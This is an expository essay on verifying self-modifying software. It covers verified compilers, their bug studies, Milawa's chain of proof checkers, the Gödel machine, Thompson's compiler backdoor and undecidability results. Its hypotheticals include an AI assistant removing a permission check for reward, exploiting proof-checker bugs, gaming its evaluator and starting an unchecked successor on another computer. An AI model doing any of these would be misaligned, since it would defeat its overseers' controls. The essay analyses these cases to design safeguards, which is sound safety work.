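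Leroy named four things that users still had to trust: the formal definitions of the source and target languages, the unverified parts such as the parser and assembler, the tools that turned the proved code into a running compiler, and the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). He thought the proof assistant was the least worrying and the definitions were perhaps the most delicate.

### Where testers found the faults

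Two groups of researchers later looked for bugs in verified software. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

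Yang and colleagues used Csmith, a random program generator, to search for bugs in C compilers, including the partly verified CompCert. They found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in its unverified front end. Two more bugs, both caught by the assembler, came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. In six years of processor time, they found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle part. The search had gaps because Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers or dynamic memory, but it found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler tested.

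Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, which is notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers read the code, compared the systems with one another and ran them on simulated networks and disks that misbehaved in permitted ways. They found 16 bugs:

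- Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the unverified code connecting the proved part to the network and disk. Verdi, for instance, assumed that one read from the network would always return a whole request, and crashed when it returned half of one.
- Three were in the verification tools. If IronFleet's theorem prover crashed, its build tool could report that any program had passed, including one that asserted a falsehood.
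- Two were in specifications. One of Chapar's checks tested a condition that was already certain to be true, so it could never fail.

In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the proved protocols, while four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year. The researchers caution against comparing these counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. In both studies, however, proof worked very well where people had applied it, and the remaining faults were in the trusted base, including the specification.

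One bug in Verdi shows how narrow a proof's coverage can be. A server crashed when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from verified code ran out of memory. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

### Gaps that only matter after a change

IronFleet's specification had a flaw like the one in the list example. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and IronFleet's code ignored the duplicate, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the altered system still passed verification even though it could carry out one request twice.

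The omission did no harm as long as nobody edited those lines. But a system that rewrote itself for speed could run faster by removing the duplicate check, and the gate would accept the new version. Gaps in a specification are therefore more dangerous in a self-modifying system than in a fixed one. A program may behave well in ways that its specification does not require, and each rewrite can remove some of that behaviour. A search for improvements will tend to remove whatever uses a lot of time or other resources.

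CompCert has had gaps of this sort too. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes errors in CompCert's lists of which registers certain instructions overwrite. The errors seem never to have caused wrong code, because CompCert did not keep lasting data in the registers missing from the lists. But some compilers leave a function's return address in its register as an optimisation. If a developer had added that optimisation to CompCert for two of the affected processor types, CompCert would have produced faulty programs, even though the proof checker would still have accepted every proof.

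A change can also make the trusted base smaller. CompCert used an unproved routine to turn instructions for copying blocks of memory into assembly code. Monniaux and Boulmé report that an error in this routine once produced wrong code on four types of processor. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes work on a variant of CompCert to speed up copying in software that shuts down nuclear reactors. An untrusted optimiser merges adjacent copies, a proved checker validates the result, and a proved routine replaces the unproved one. Berard and Kreckel had set out both to add the optimisation and to shrink the trusted base, and this required changes to the compiler's model of memory. Optimising only for speed would not have given a reason to replace the unproved routine.

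How much to leave in the trusted base depends partly on how much work it would take to verify. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks generated C code against its specification. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) explains that the tool trusts the ordinary compiler Clang and leaves users to make sure that a different compiler or setting does not change the program's meaning. This is reasonable when a person chooses the compiler, but if the system being checked could choose its own, verification would have to cover that choice too.

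### The verifier regress

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, objects more generally that a proof deserves trust only if the verifier that checked it does. The verifier may contain mistakes, so a second verifier must check it, a third must check the second, and so on. A verifier that checks itself does not end the regress, because an error might make it wrongly approve itself. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can bring the probability of correctness ever closer to 100% but never to 100%. He also argues that AI is unverifiable, because an AI can serve as a verifier and no verifier is fully verifiable.

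The first conclusion is correct, but it doesn't establish how much doubt remains. By the same standard, seL4 and the multiplication table are unverifiable. Whether the doubt is worrying depends on its size, which engineers can reduce in two ways.

Finding a proof may take an enormous program, but a small one can check it. Klein and colleagues point out that Isabelle can export its proofs for a small, simple program to check. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, describes an attempt to find out how small a practical checker can be, and projects that verify one proof assistant's foundations inside another. Small checkers still have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite a count averaging one critical bug found in Coq per year. One of these bugs let users prove a contradiction by defining a type with more than 255 cases. But they think it very unlikely that somebody would accidentally exploit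 such a bug in a way that looked innocent, passed testing and let a bad optimisation through.

Engineers can also build a second checker separately. If each checker would wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. Berard and Kreckel describe this practice in nuclear software, where the program that verifies generated code is not allowed to share source code with the program that generates it. Full independence is hard to achieve. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, but in their own work they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result for a test program.

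These measures largely answer the regress objection to proof checking. They do not protect against an incomplete specification, because two independent checkers that use it will both accept the same bad program. Yampolskiy also quotes a simpler warning from the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith that a program "proven correct" may still not do what its author intended. The bug studies support Smith's point much more directly than they support the regress.

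### What AI-written proofs change

AI models can now write machine-checked proofs as well as code, which mainly reduces the human work a proof takes. Most of seL4's 20 person-years went on finding invariants and guiding the prover, and an AI can do that work. Nobody has to trust the AI. Monniaux and Boulmé explain that the parts of Coq that construct proofs may use any method, including calling outside tools, because Coq's kernel checks the finished proof. If proofs come to need little enough human work, a gate could require a new one for every rewrite, which was impractical when a small but awkward change took one person-year.

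Bugs in the proof checker also matter more when proofs are easy to produce. Monniaux and Boulmé are reassuring about Coq's bugs, but they assume that nobody is trying to exploit them. An AI trained to get proofs accepted may find such a bug simply because exploiting it works. IronFleet's build tool would have been an easy target because it could report success when the prover crashed. Fonseca and colleagues recommend designing tools to report failure whenever anything unexpected happens, and regularly testing that they still reject false statements.

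AI can also help look for gaps in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that randomly disables parts of a program and checks whether it still passes verification. If the altered program passes, the specification may be missing something. The tool rediscovered the IronFleet gap after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on which function it was altering. An AI could run many such searches and choose its alterations more intelligently.

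People must still decide whether a gap in a specification is an error. When Fonseca and colleagues reported the missing requirement, IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about it and that their definition of consistency did not include it. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. The two sides agreed on the technical facts but disagreed about what the system was supposed to guarantee, and a better prover would not have settled that disagreement.

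### Whether loyalty to a goal can be specified

A company can specify what respecting permissions means by writing down who may delete which folder. It may forget a case, such as delegated permission, but it knows what kind of statement to write.

The seL4 proof shows that user programs cannot subvert the kernel, whatever they do. This suggests that Gerwin Klein, who led the work on seL4, went too far in holding, as Yampolskiy quotes him, that nobody can verify the safety of a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected, because nobody knows what it will do. An unpredictable AI could run on such a kernel, and a proof could cover its access to files however often it rewrote itself, provided it could not rewrite the kernel or obtain permissions it should not have.

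Loyalty to a goal is different because it concerns what the AI is trying to achieve with its access. Suppose the file assistant's goal is to serve the company's interests. A specification could require that the text of the goal never change. A gate could check this easily, but a later version of the assistant might interpret the same text differently or ignore it. The specification could instead forbid certain acts, such as sending files to a competitor. An assistant could avoid all of these acts and still be disloyal, for instance by quietly giving managers bad advice.

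A third possibility is to define loyalty by results, so that the assistant must choose whichever action best serves the company. This requires a formal definition of the company's interests and a model of how actions affect them. Yampolskiy cites researchers on verified AI who doubt that engineers can always specify even which features of the environment such a model should include. If the model is wrong, a successor could be proven loyal under it and still harm the company's actual interests.

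Preserving a goal is easier to prove when designers build an AI around an explicit one, such as a formula for scoring outcomes. They can then define "the same goal" as the same formula, used in the same way to choose actions, and try to prove that every successor keeps it. Most current AI systems have no such formula. Their goals, so far as they have any, come from training and are spread across billions of numerical parameters, and nobody yet knows how to specify which sets of parameters would give a system a particular goal. For these systems, people can today write specifications that cover particular acts and limits on access. These may be well worth proving, but a successor could meet all of them and still have a different goal.

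## Proving a property of a program that rewrites itself

Computer scientists have proved properties of programs that overwrite their own instructions, and of one program that replaces its own proof checker. The proofs of seL4 and CompCert, by contrast, concern code that stays the same while it runs. When developers change that code, they can repair the proof before anyone relies on the new version. A program that rewrites itself can change its instructions as it runs, with no pause for anyone to repair a proof about them.

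### Code as changeable memory

The usual rules for Hoare triples assume that the code between the precondition and the postcondition never changes. But instructions are numbers in memory, and a running program can overwrite them if it has permission to write there. In 2007 Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg published a proof system that drops this assumption. According to Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, their system allows blocks of code to overlap and to be present only some of the time. Before a program starts executing at an address, the proof must show that one of the blocks specified for that address is there. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg used Coq to verify a long list of small programs, some of which generate code as they run.

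Myreen uses a simpler rule, which moves the code C out of the middle of the triple and into the conditions on either side:

```
{P} C {Q}   =   {P, and memory holds C}  (nothing)  {Q, and memory holds C}
```

Once a proof's conditions include the code, the code can differ before and after a step, just as a variable's value can. Suppose a running total starts at zero and the instruction at address 5 adds 1 to it, but the program overwrites that instruction with one that adds 2 before reaching it. The total stays even, although the original instruction would have made it odd. Proving this requires one extra condition, "address 5 holds 'add 2'", which becomes true at the overwrite and remains true whenever the program reaches that address.

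Real processors keep copies of recent instructions in a cache and may run an old copy after the program has changed the original. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg's model omits this. Myreen's includes it and assumes that only one kind of jump is certain to clear the cache. In the example, the proof would fail unless the program made such a jump after the overwrite and before reaching address 5.

### Compilers that write code as they run

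A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine code while the program runs. Web browsers use such compilers to speed up JavaScript. Myreen verified two just-in-time compilers for a toy language with eight instructions. The first translates the whole program and then runs the result. The second translates each piece only when execution reaches it, so it has to alter code that has already run. Wherever the program could branch, the second compiler initially writes a call to its code generator. When that call runs, the generator translates the next piece if it hasn't already, then replaces the call with a direct jump to the translation.

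The invariant for this second compiler must describe partly generated code. It includes a table of the instructions translated so far and the addresses of their translations. The machine code at each address must do what the original instruction requires. Each branch must be either a call to the generator or a jump to the correct place, and the generator must still be in memory. Replacing a call with a jump changes the code but preserves these conditions. By induction, the machine code computes what the original program would have computed, whichever branches it takes and in whatever order.

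Self-modification made the proof longer but still manageable. The first compiler took 1,231 lines of new proof and the second took 2,550, and both drew on about 8,200 lines from earlier work. But neither compiler performs optimisations, and work on realistic programs is still at an early stage. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) presents a tool for machine-checked proofs about real code that alters parts of its own instructions. It includes a detailed proof about a toy program but only a sketch for a hot patcher, which updates other software without stopping it.

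A just-in-time compiler also makes only changes that its designer planned. Its generator can write only translations, so Myreen could prove in advance that every possible change was acceptable. A system that improves itself has to consider changes nobody planned, so each one has to be checked for acceptability as it arises.

### Milawa's chain of proof checkers

Milawa is a theorem prover that checks its own replacements. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how it starts with a small, simple proof checker and replaces it with more powerful ones. Its kernel, or core, has 1,700 lines of Lisp code. About 800 of them define the original checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows one of the logic's basic rules.

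Such proofs are very long. For instance, "B or A" follows from "A or B", but the original checker has no rule for this swap. The proof must first introduce "not A, or A" and then combine it with "A or B" under another rule. A checker that accepted the swap as a single step would allow shorter proofs, but if a shortcut like this were faulty, the checker would accept false theorems.

Milawa's kernel therefore has a command called `switch`, which installs a new checker only if the user has already proved a statement called the fidelity claim:

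*Whenever the new checker accepts something as a proof, there exists a proof of the same conclusion that the original checker accepts.*

The kernel switches to the new checker only after the current checker has accepted the proof of this claim. The new checker can then check the proof for its own successor. Milawa goes through eleven levels in this way. Level 2 adds 26 shortcuts, including the swap. Later levels add reasoning about equality, splitting a problem into cases, and rewriting formulas with known theorems. The level 11 checker is an automatic theorem prover that can carry out a whole sequence of these methods as one step.

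Davis and Myreen measured the benefit on one moderately difficult theorem. At level 1, the attempt to build a proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The level 2 proof took almost nine hours to check, and the level 11 proof took less than three minutes. The intermediate levels were necessary because a proof that level 11 was trustworthy would have been far too large to write out for the original checker.

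The property that survives is that each checker accepts only what the original checker could, in principle, prove. This is trivially true of the original. Now suppose it is true of the current checker, and the current checker accepts the fidelity claim for a replacement:

1. The original checker could prove the fidelity claim too.
2. The original logic proves only true statements, so the claim is true.
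3. The replacement therefore also accepts only what the original checker could prove.

Every fidelity claim refers to the original checker rather than the previous one, so the argument holds for any number of replacements and the property cannot gradually weaken.

The second step depends on the original logic proving only true statements, which Milawa does not prove. Davis and Myreen proved this in HOL4, a separate theorem prover with a stronger logic. Milawa's checkers verify one another only against the original rules, which avoids the limit that Löb's theorem places on what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

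The fidelity claim concerns the mathematical definition of the new checker, but the kernel runs compiled code, so even a valid claim is useful only if the two match. If a user could redefine a function after proving the claim, the gate would have approved a program that no longer existed. The kernel prevents this by recording every definition it passes to the underlying Lisp system and blocking any redefinition of its own functions. User-defined functions also cannot print. Milawa announces a theorem by printing it, so a function that could print could forge an announcement without involving the checker.

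Davis and Myreen also verified the Lisp system, called Jitawa, down to its 8,200 machine instructions. Their final theorem is that, whatever commands a user gives, including any use of `switch`, Milawa running on Jitawa will report only formulas that are true in its logic. The theorem also allows Milawa to stop with an error message, so a version that always stopped immediately would satisfy it. They ruled out this case by running all eleven levels, which took five days.

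Verifying the kernel exposed two minor bugs, even though its author had deliberately kept it simple and many careful people had read it. Neither bug seemed to allow a false theorem. The trusted base still includes HOL4, the model of the processor, the hardware, the operating system and the definition of truth in Milawa's logic. Developing and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years in total.

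Milawa is strong evidence that a program can repeatedly replace a central part of itself, in ways not specified in its kernel, without losing an exact property. But it allows only a narrow kind of improvement. With enough time and memory, the first checker could have proved everything the level 11 checker can. A checker that used a new assumption, such as a discovery about the outside world, would fail the fidelity test even if the assumption was correct. A system meant to learn would need a rule that allowed such assumptions.

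### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he first described in 2003, has a much more permissive rule. It is a theoretical machine designed to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. Its software consists of a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher, which looks for worthwhile rewrites. In Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's account, a rewrite may change any of this software, including the proof searcher, but not the clock or the input channel, which are part of the hardware.

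Before the machine makes a rewrite, the searcher must prove a theorem of this form:

```
expected reward from making this rewrite now
        >  expected reward from continuing to search
```

The proof that a rewrite is worthwhile starts from axioms stored in the machine, which describe its hardware, its initial state, the rewards and costs, what it can assume about its environment, how to handle uncertainty, and how to calculate expected reward. The expected reward of not rewriting yet includes the chance that further searching would find a better rewrite, so the machine should wait if it can prove that one is likely to appear soon.

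Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost directly from this comparison. If the axioms are consistent and expected reward can be written as a formula, every rewrite a Gödel machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making the rewrite is better than continuing to search for an alternative. It does not mean that the new program is the best possible one, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove worthwhile. If it never does, it keeps running its initial software.

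For a proof to guarantee that a rewrite is better in reality, the axioms must be true as well as consistent. If they described a processor that never makes arithmetic errors, and the real one sometimes did, the machine could prove that a rewrite was beneficial when it wasn't. The axioms about the environment seem the hardest to get right.

A Gödel machine does not necessarily preserve any particular safety rule. Suppose the file assistant were a Gödel machine that received a reward for each completed task and a small penalty for each deletion without permission. If it could prove that skipping the permission check would gain more reward from completed tasks than it would lose in penalties, it would remove the check. The machine would be working as designed, because it guarantees only that each change is better according to its current reward calculation and axioms. To make permission an absolute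 requirement, a designer would have to write it into the theorem the searcher must prove, or keep the check somewhere the machine could not edit.

### Where the rule is kept

All these designs subject every change to a rule, and they differ in whether the system can edit that rule:

| System | What it may rewrite | Rule for each change | Where the rule is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myreen's incremental compiler | The machine code it generates | New code must do what the original instruction requires | In the fixed code generator, which Myreen proved correct in advance |
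| Milawa | Its proof checker | The fidelity claim must have a proof | In the kernel, which no command can alter |
| Gödel machine | All its software | Rewriting must have a higher expected reward than searching on | In software that the machine may rewrite |

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang derive a corollary that no safety rule inside a program's rewritable source is unconditionally secure. This result is most directly relevant to the Gödel machine. They point out that the text of the machine's axioms is in the rewritable region, so only the machine's own evaluation of changes protects that text.

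The corollary concerns programs that contain an encoded description of themselves, from which they can reconstruct their complete source. Each program also contains a modifier, which proposes a new version, and an evaluator, which assesses the current one. The program produces a successor and stops, and the successor then starts afresh. This makes self-editing more practical because no version has to overwrite the instruction it is executing.

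The program can replace even the part of itself that carries out the edits, and it keeps working throughout. In the proof, the replacement takes three steps. One version copies the new part in as inactive data. The next version changes a setting so that its successor will start from the new part. A later version, already running on the new part, overwrites the old one.

Edits to the safety rule are possible, but a given program need not make them. Under Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's definitions, each version's modifier and evaluator determine its only successor. A program whose modifier always returns the source unchanged fits these definitions and will never edit its safety rule, so the theorem behind the corollary, taken literally, is false for that program. To reach every part of the source, the proof substitutes a modifier that goes through all possible contents and an evaluator that accepts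 everything. The result therefore applies if a person or a fault can make those substitutions. It shows that nothing in the structure of the source would stop a bad modifier, which is a good reason to keep the gate where the system cannot write.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang go further and argue that human and institutional oversight is currently the only natural boundary outside the program. Milawa seems to be a counterexample, at least for a property that people can state exactly. Its protected kernel is part of the same program as the checkers it replaces, and is "outside" only in the sense that no command can modify it.

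Protecting the rule also does not ensure that every change goes through it. An AI with network access could write a successor without the rule and start it on another computer, leaving its own protected core unchanged. Milawa avoids this problem because Jitawa lets it do little beyond reading input, calculating, defining functions and printing. An AI agent that writes and runs software has far more ways to bypass the rule, so the protection has to cover the programs it can launch as well as the code it can edit.

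### Properties that survive rebuilding unseen

Besides losing wanted properties, programs can keep unwanted ones that are very hard to remove. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example relied on the common practice of writing a compiler in its own language and using the existing version to build the next.

Ken Thompson began with a harmless case. In the language C, the symbol `\v` stands for the character with code 11. The first time programmers add this symbol to a compiler, they must write the number 11 in its source. Once they have built that version, they can replace the number with `\v`, because the compiler now translates it correctly. Every later build still contains the number, although the source no longer does.

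Thompson then described a compiler with two hidden additions, one that inserted a backdoor when compiling the login program and another that inserted both additions when compiling a compiler. An attacker could build this compiler once and then delete the additions from its source. Anyone who later used the infected compiler to compile the clean source would get another infected compiler.

The infection in Thompson's attack is an invariant of rebuilding. The first bad compiler has it, and each rebuild passes it on as long as the compiler can recognise its successor's source code. This happens without any check approving the infection, and a check that read only the source code would accept every build. Davis and Myreen list the C compiler used to build the software beneath HOL4 among the things a sceptic might doubt. An attack like Thompson's could hide in that compiler.

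David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, which he described in 2005 and set out fully in a 2009 dissertation. It tests whether a compiler that was built from its own source really matches that source:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

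The compiler from the first step will usually contain different machine code from the suspect, because an unrelated compiler produced it. But if the suspect is uninfected, both are translations of the same source, so they should behave alike and produce identical files when they compile that source. An infected suspect would contain extra code, and the files would differ. Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC, and it detected one that had been deliberately corrupted.

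The method works only if the second compiler does not carry the same infection and if compiling the same source always gives the same output. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so people still have to check that the source is acceptable. These conditions are reasonable for a compiler but much harder to meet for an AI model that trains its successor, because nobody can read a trained model's behaviour from its training code and data as they can read a compiler's from its source. Independent training runs usually produce different parameters, so a bit-by-bit comparison would usually fail even when nothing is wrong.

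## What undecidability rules out

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that nobody can build a gate that takes any proposed successor, in any form, and always reports correctly whether it has the designated property. His theorem does not rule out certifying a self-modifying system as safe for long, although some writers have concluded from it that this is impossible.

### Rice's theorem

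A semantic property concerns what a program does, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property.

The usual proof relies on an earlier result of Alan Turing's, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually halt or run forever. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains the proof with a short program that performs an unsafe action. For the file assistant, the program would be:

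```
run program X, with no access to the files
delete the shared folder without permission
```

This program breaks the permission rule if X halts and keeps it if X runs forever. An algorithm that could determine whether any given program keeps the rule could therefore determine whether any given X halts, which Turing showed is impossible.

### A candidate that defeats the gate

Rice's theorem implies that every gate that always halts makes a mistake somewhere. Moser and colleagues show how to construct a candidate on which a given gate fails. They score a program 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and score it 0 otherwise. The current program, p, outputs 0 and so scores 0. The gate always halts, and it should accept a candidate exactly when the candidate scores higher than p. The candidate q works as follows:

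```
run the gate on the pair (p, q)
if the gate accepts q:  output 0
if the gate rejects q:  output 1
```

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is incomplete. The same argument applies to a rule about permission. A candidate could delete a folder without permission if the gate accepts it and follow the rule if the gate rejects it, so either verdict would be a mistake.

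The candidate has to run the gate on its own code. The recursion theorem, due to the logician Stephen Kleene, shows that a program can do this without containing an endless series of copies of itself. Kleene proved that for any mechanical procedure that turns the text of one program into the text of another, there is some program whose behaviour the procedure leaves unchanged. Here, the procedure takes any program e and writes a new program that runs the gate on (p, e) and outputs 0 if the gate accepts e and 1 if it rejects e. Let q be a program whose behaviour this procedure leaves unchanged. Then q outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it.

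A program can refer to itself in this way by rebuilding its text from a template. The template has a gap, and filling the gap with a quoted copy of the template produces the complete program. On an ordinary computer, a running program can do this more easily by copying its own code from memory, as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out.

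Kleene's theorem also gives a short proof of Rice's theorem, set out in the Alignment Forum explainer *Rice's theorem*. If an algorithm could always detect a property, a procedure could replace every program that has the property with one that lacks it, and vice versa. That procedure would change the behaviour of every program, which Kleene proved no procedure can do.

### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

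Developers may not need a verdict on every candidate, because finding one good successor among many proposals might be enough. Moser and colleagues prove that no search procedure can guarantee finding one in general, even if it can read the code of the generator that produces the proposals. In their counterexample, the generator proposes one unusual candidate and otherwise only copies of p. The unusual candidate runs the search procedure on this same generator, then outputs 0 if the procedure chose it and 1 if not. It is therefore an improvement only if the procedure does not choose it, so the procedure either picks a program that is no improvement or misses the only improvement on offer.

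Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and gives the right answer about every pair of programs with probability at least two-thirds. A second program could calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts a candidate by checking every possible sequence of flips, and accept the candidate if that probability is at least a half. This program would be a perfect gate that uses no randomness, which cannot exist. The argument does not rule out a gate that rarely errs on the candidates it is actually given.

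Hiding the gate's code can stop a proposer from building q on purpose, but q still exists, and the proposer may learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. If a person makes the gate's decisions, the theorem does not apply, because it covers only algorithms, but the person may still decide incorrectly.

An ordinary optimiser is unlikely to produce by chance a program like q, which runs its own gate and does the opposite. CSER remarks that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. Moser and colleagues regard q as the formal counterpart of a more familiar problem, in which a system learns what its evaluator rewards and optimises for that. The comparison is useful but inexact, because a system can exploit a weak test without any self-reference.

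### What a time limit restores

The impossibility depends on candidates being able to run indefinitely. A gate could instead score only a candidate's first million steps, consider at most 100 proposals, and limit the time spent generating each one. It could then run every candidate for a million steps and compare the scores. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always halts, accepts only candidates that improve the time-limited score, and finds such a candidate if the proposals include one.

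The candidate q no longer defeats the gate, because q has to run the gate, which takes more than a million steps. So q runs out of time and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. The limits can differ from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

However, a gate that is perfect for the timed score can still let the true score fall. This happened in the earlier example with twenty tasks, and the construction works for any even number of tasks, n. After i updates, the timed score is i and the true score is n − i, so the scores are equal when the program has lost half of its original abilities. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast such a loss could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of the longer tests meant to reveal it.

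A time limit on checking is more useful if it also applies when the system is in service. Without that limit, a file assistant could follow the permission rule for the million steps checked and break it on the next one. If the computer shuts down every version after a million steps, checking those steps covers everything the version will do on the inputs tested.

### Whether a property survives the next rewrite

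*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, asks whether an algorithm can determine in advance if a property will survive a system's next change. He represents self-modification by a rule that turns each program into its successor. A program keeps its status under this rule if it and its successor either both have a property P or both lack it. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a program keeps its status, provided that the rule meets certain conditions, chiefly that the successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour and that the rule makes at least one program lose P. The proof applies Rice's theorem, since keeping one's status is itself a non-trivial semantic property.

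Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will have P, even if the current program is known to have it. He also concludes that an algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only once the system has stopped changing semantically, meaning that its later versions all compute the same function. He considers such a system narrow, so he holds that a system cannot have both certified lasting safety and general intelligence. He does not claim that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

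The first conclusion does not follow from the theorem, as his own example shows. There, P is the property of giving an answer for every input, and the rule produces a successor that gives an answer only for the input 0. Every program that has P therefore loses it at the next step, so anyone who knows that the current program has P can predict that its successor will lack it. The theorem still holds, but only because no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has P.

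Another example does support the first conclusion. Suppose version 0 of the file assistant certainly follows the permission rule and stores a program X as unused data. Its successor will run X and then delete the shared folder without permission, so the successor follows the rule only if X runs forever. No algorithm can decide, for every program X, whether X runs forever. Therefore no algorithm can predict, for every rewrite, whether the successor will follow the rule, even when the starting version certainly does.

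The second conclusion has a more serious flaw, because particular cases may still be provable even when no algorithm decides every case. CSER makes this point by analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* notes that people can often tell whether a program will halt without running it. Certifying a self-modifying system requires a proof that the changes permitted in that system preserve P, and the proof method need not work for every other system. Milawa, a theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker, is a real example. Each new checker accepted arguments that the previous one would have rejected, so the changes were semantic, but Milawa's kernel required a proof of fidelity before every switch.

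### A filter that outlasts every rewrite

The second conclusion fails for an even simpler system. Suppose a program writes text, and a filter stands between the program and the outside world. The filter replaces the symbol # with a space and passes on everything else. The program cannot alter or bypass the filter, but it may rewrite all of its own code, by any method and as often as it likes. The proof that this system never emits # is an induction:

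- The filter is in place at the start.
- Every permitted rewrite leaves it in place.
- While it is in place, no # gets out.

The filter works with any program behind it, even one whose behavior nobody can predict, so nobody needs to examine the new versions. The system can keep changing what it computes indefinitely. For example, version 1 might sort lists, version 2 might translate French, and version 3 might prove theorems. The program also loses no computing power, because it can write "hash" instead of #.

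Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict the permitted changes, but says that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. Here the sacrifice is one symbol. His second conclusion should therefore be much narrower, covering only systems without such a restriction. Even among those, it may be possible to prove that a particular system will keep the property.

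Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by other AI systems cannot solve the problem. He says a supervisor weaker than the system it checks has blind spots that the system could exploit, while one strong enough to avoid them would be another general AI that needs its own supervisor. The filter, however, is much weaker than the program behind it but has no blind spot for #, because it controls the output directly and does not have to predict it. He also proves that any verifier that examines only finitely many inputs can miss a fault on an input it did not examine. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but a proof about a program's code can cover infinitely many inputs, as the proof about finding the largest number covered lists of every length.

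Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in a paper that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs, so guaranteeing its safety would require guaranteeing the safety of every program. CSER replied that engineers could design the machine not to run arbitrary programs. That restriction would make today's AI agents much less useful, because they constantly write and run new code. The filter may offer a less restrictive solution, in which the agent can run any program as long as every output passes through a check the agent cannot change.

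The filter example is easy because anybody can recognise a #. A filter that enforces permissions would have to be a check that the assistant cannot edit, like the access controls in seL4. A filter that enforces loyalty to a goal would have to recognise disloyal advice, and nobody knows how to specify exactly what makes advice disloyal.

### Programs that always halt

Melo and colleagues propose a more general filter. They accept that no algorithm can check arbitrary AI systems, and recommend building AI from parts that provably have the desired property, combined in ways that provably preserve it. In one of their designs, a "judge" function checks each output together with its input. If the output fails, the system replaces it with one that is certain to pass, so the system never gives an answer that the judge would reject. Melo and colleagues recognise that the main practical difficulty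 is writing the judge.

Melo and colleagues also require the AI to halt, because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. A language model with a limit on answer length always halts, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may not. They would add something like a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Whether this is necessary depends on the property. A program that never answers cannot output a #, so the filter works whether or not the program halts. Halting matters for a property such as "every request receives an approved reply".

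Melo and colleagues say that if a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable. That is true if it has only finitely many possible inputs, as in their main example, but halting alone is not enough. *design implement and verify*, a post on LessWrong, describes a strange program for adding two whole numbers, a and b:

```
run program T for a steps
if T has halted:  return a + b - 1
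otherwise:        return a + b
```

This program halts for every a and b, but it adds correctly in all cases only if T runs forever. So no algorithm can decide, for every choice of T, whether the program is a correct adder. The post offers this example as reassurance, since someone building a calculator only has to find one program that adds and would have no reason to choose this one.

Gumbau Mezquita has a different objection to Melo and colleagues. He agrees that exhaustive search can settle whether a single finite system is safe. But a self-modifying system may turn into another finite system, so he thinks a guarantee would have to cover all finite systems, whatever their size. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI to finite machines that halt moves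 the undecidability elsewhere rather than removing it.

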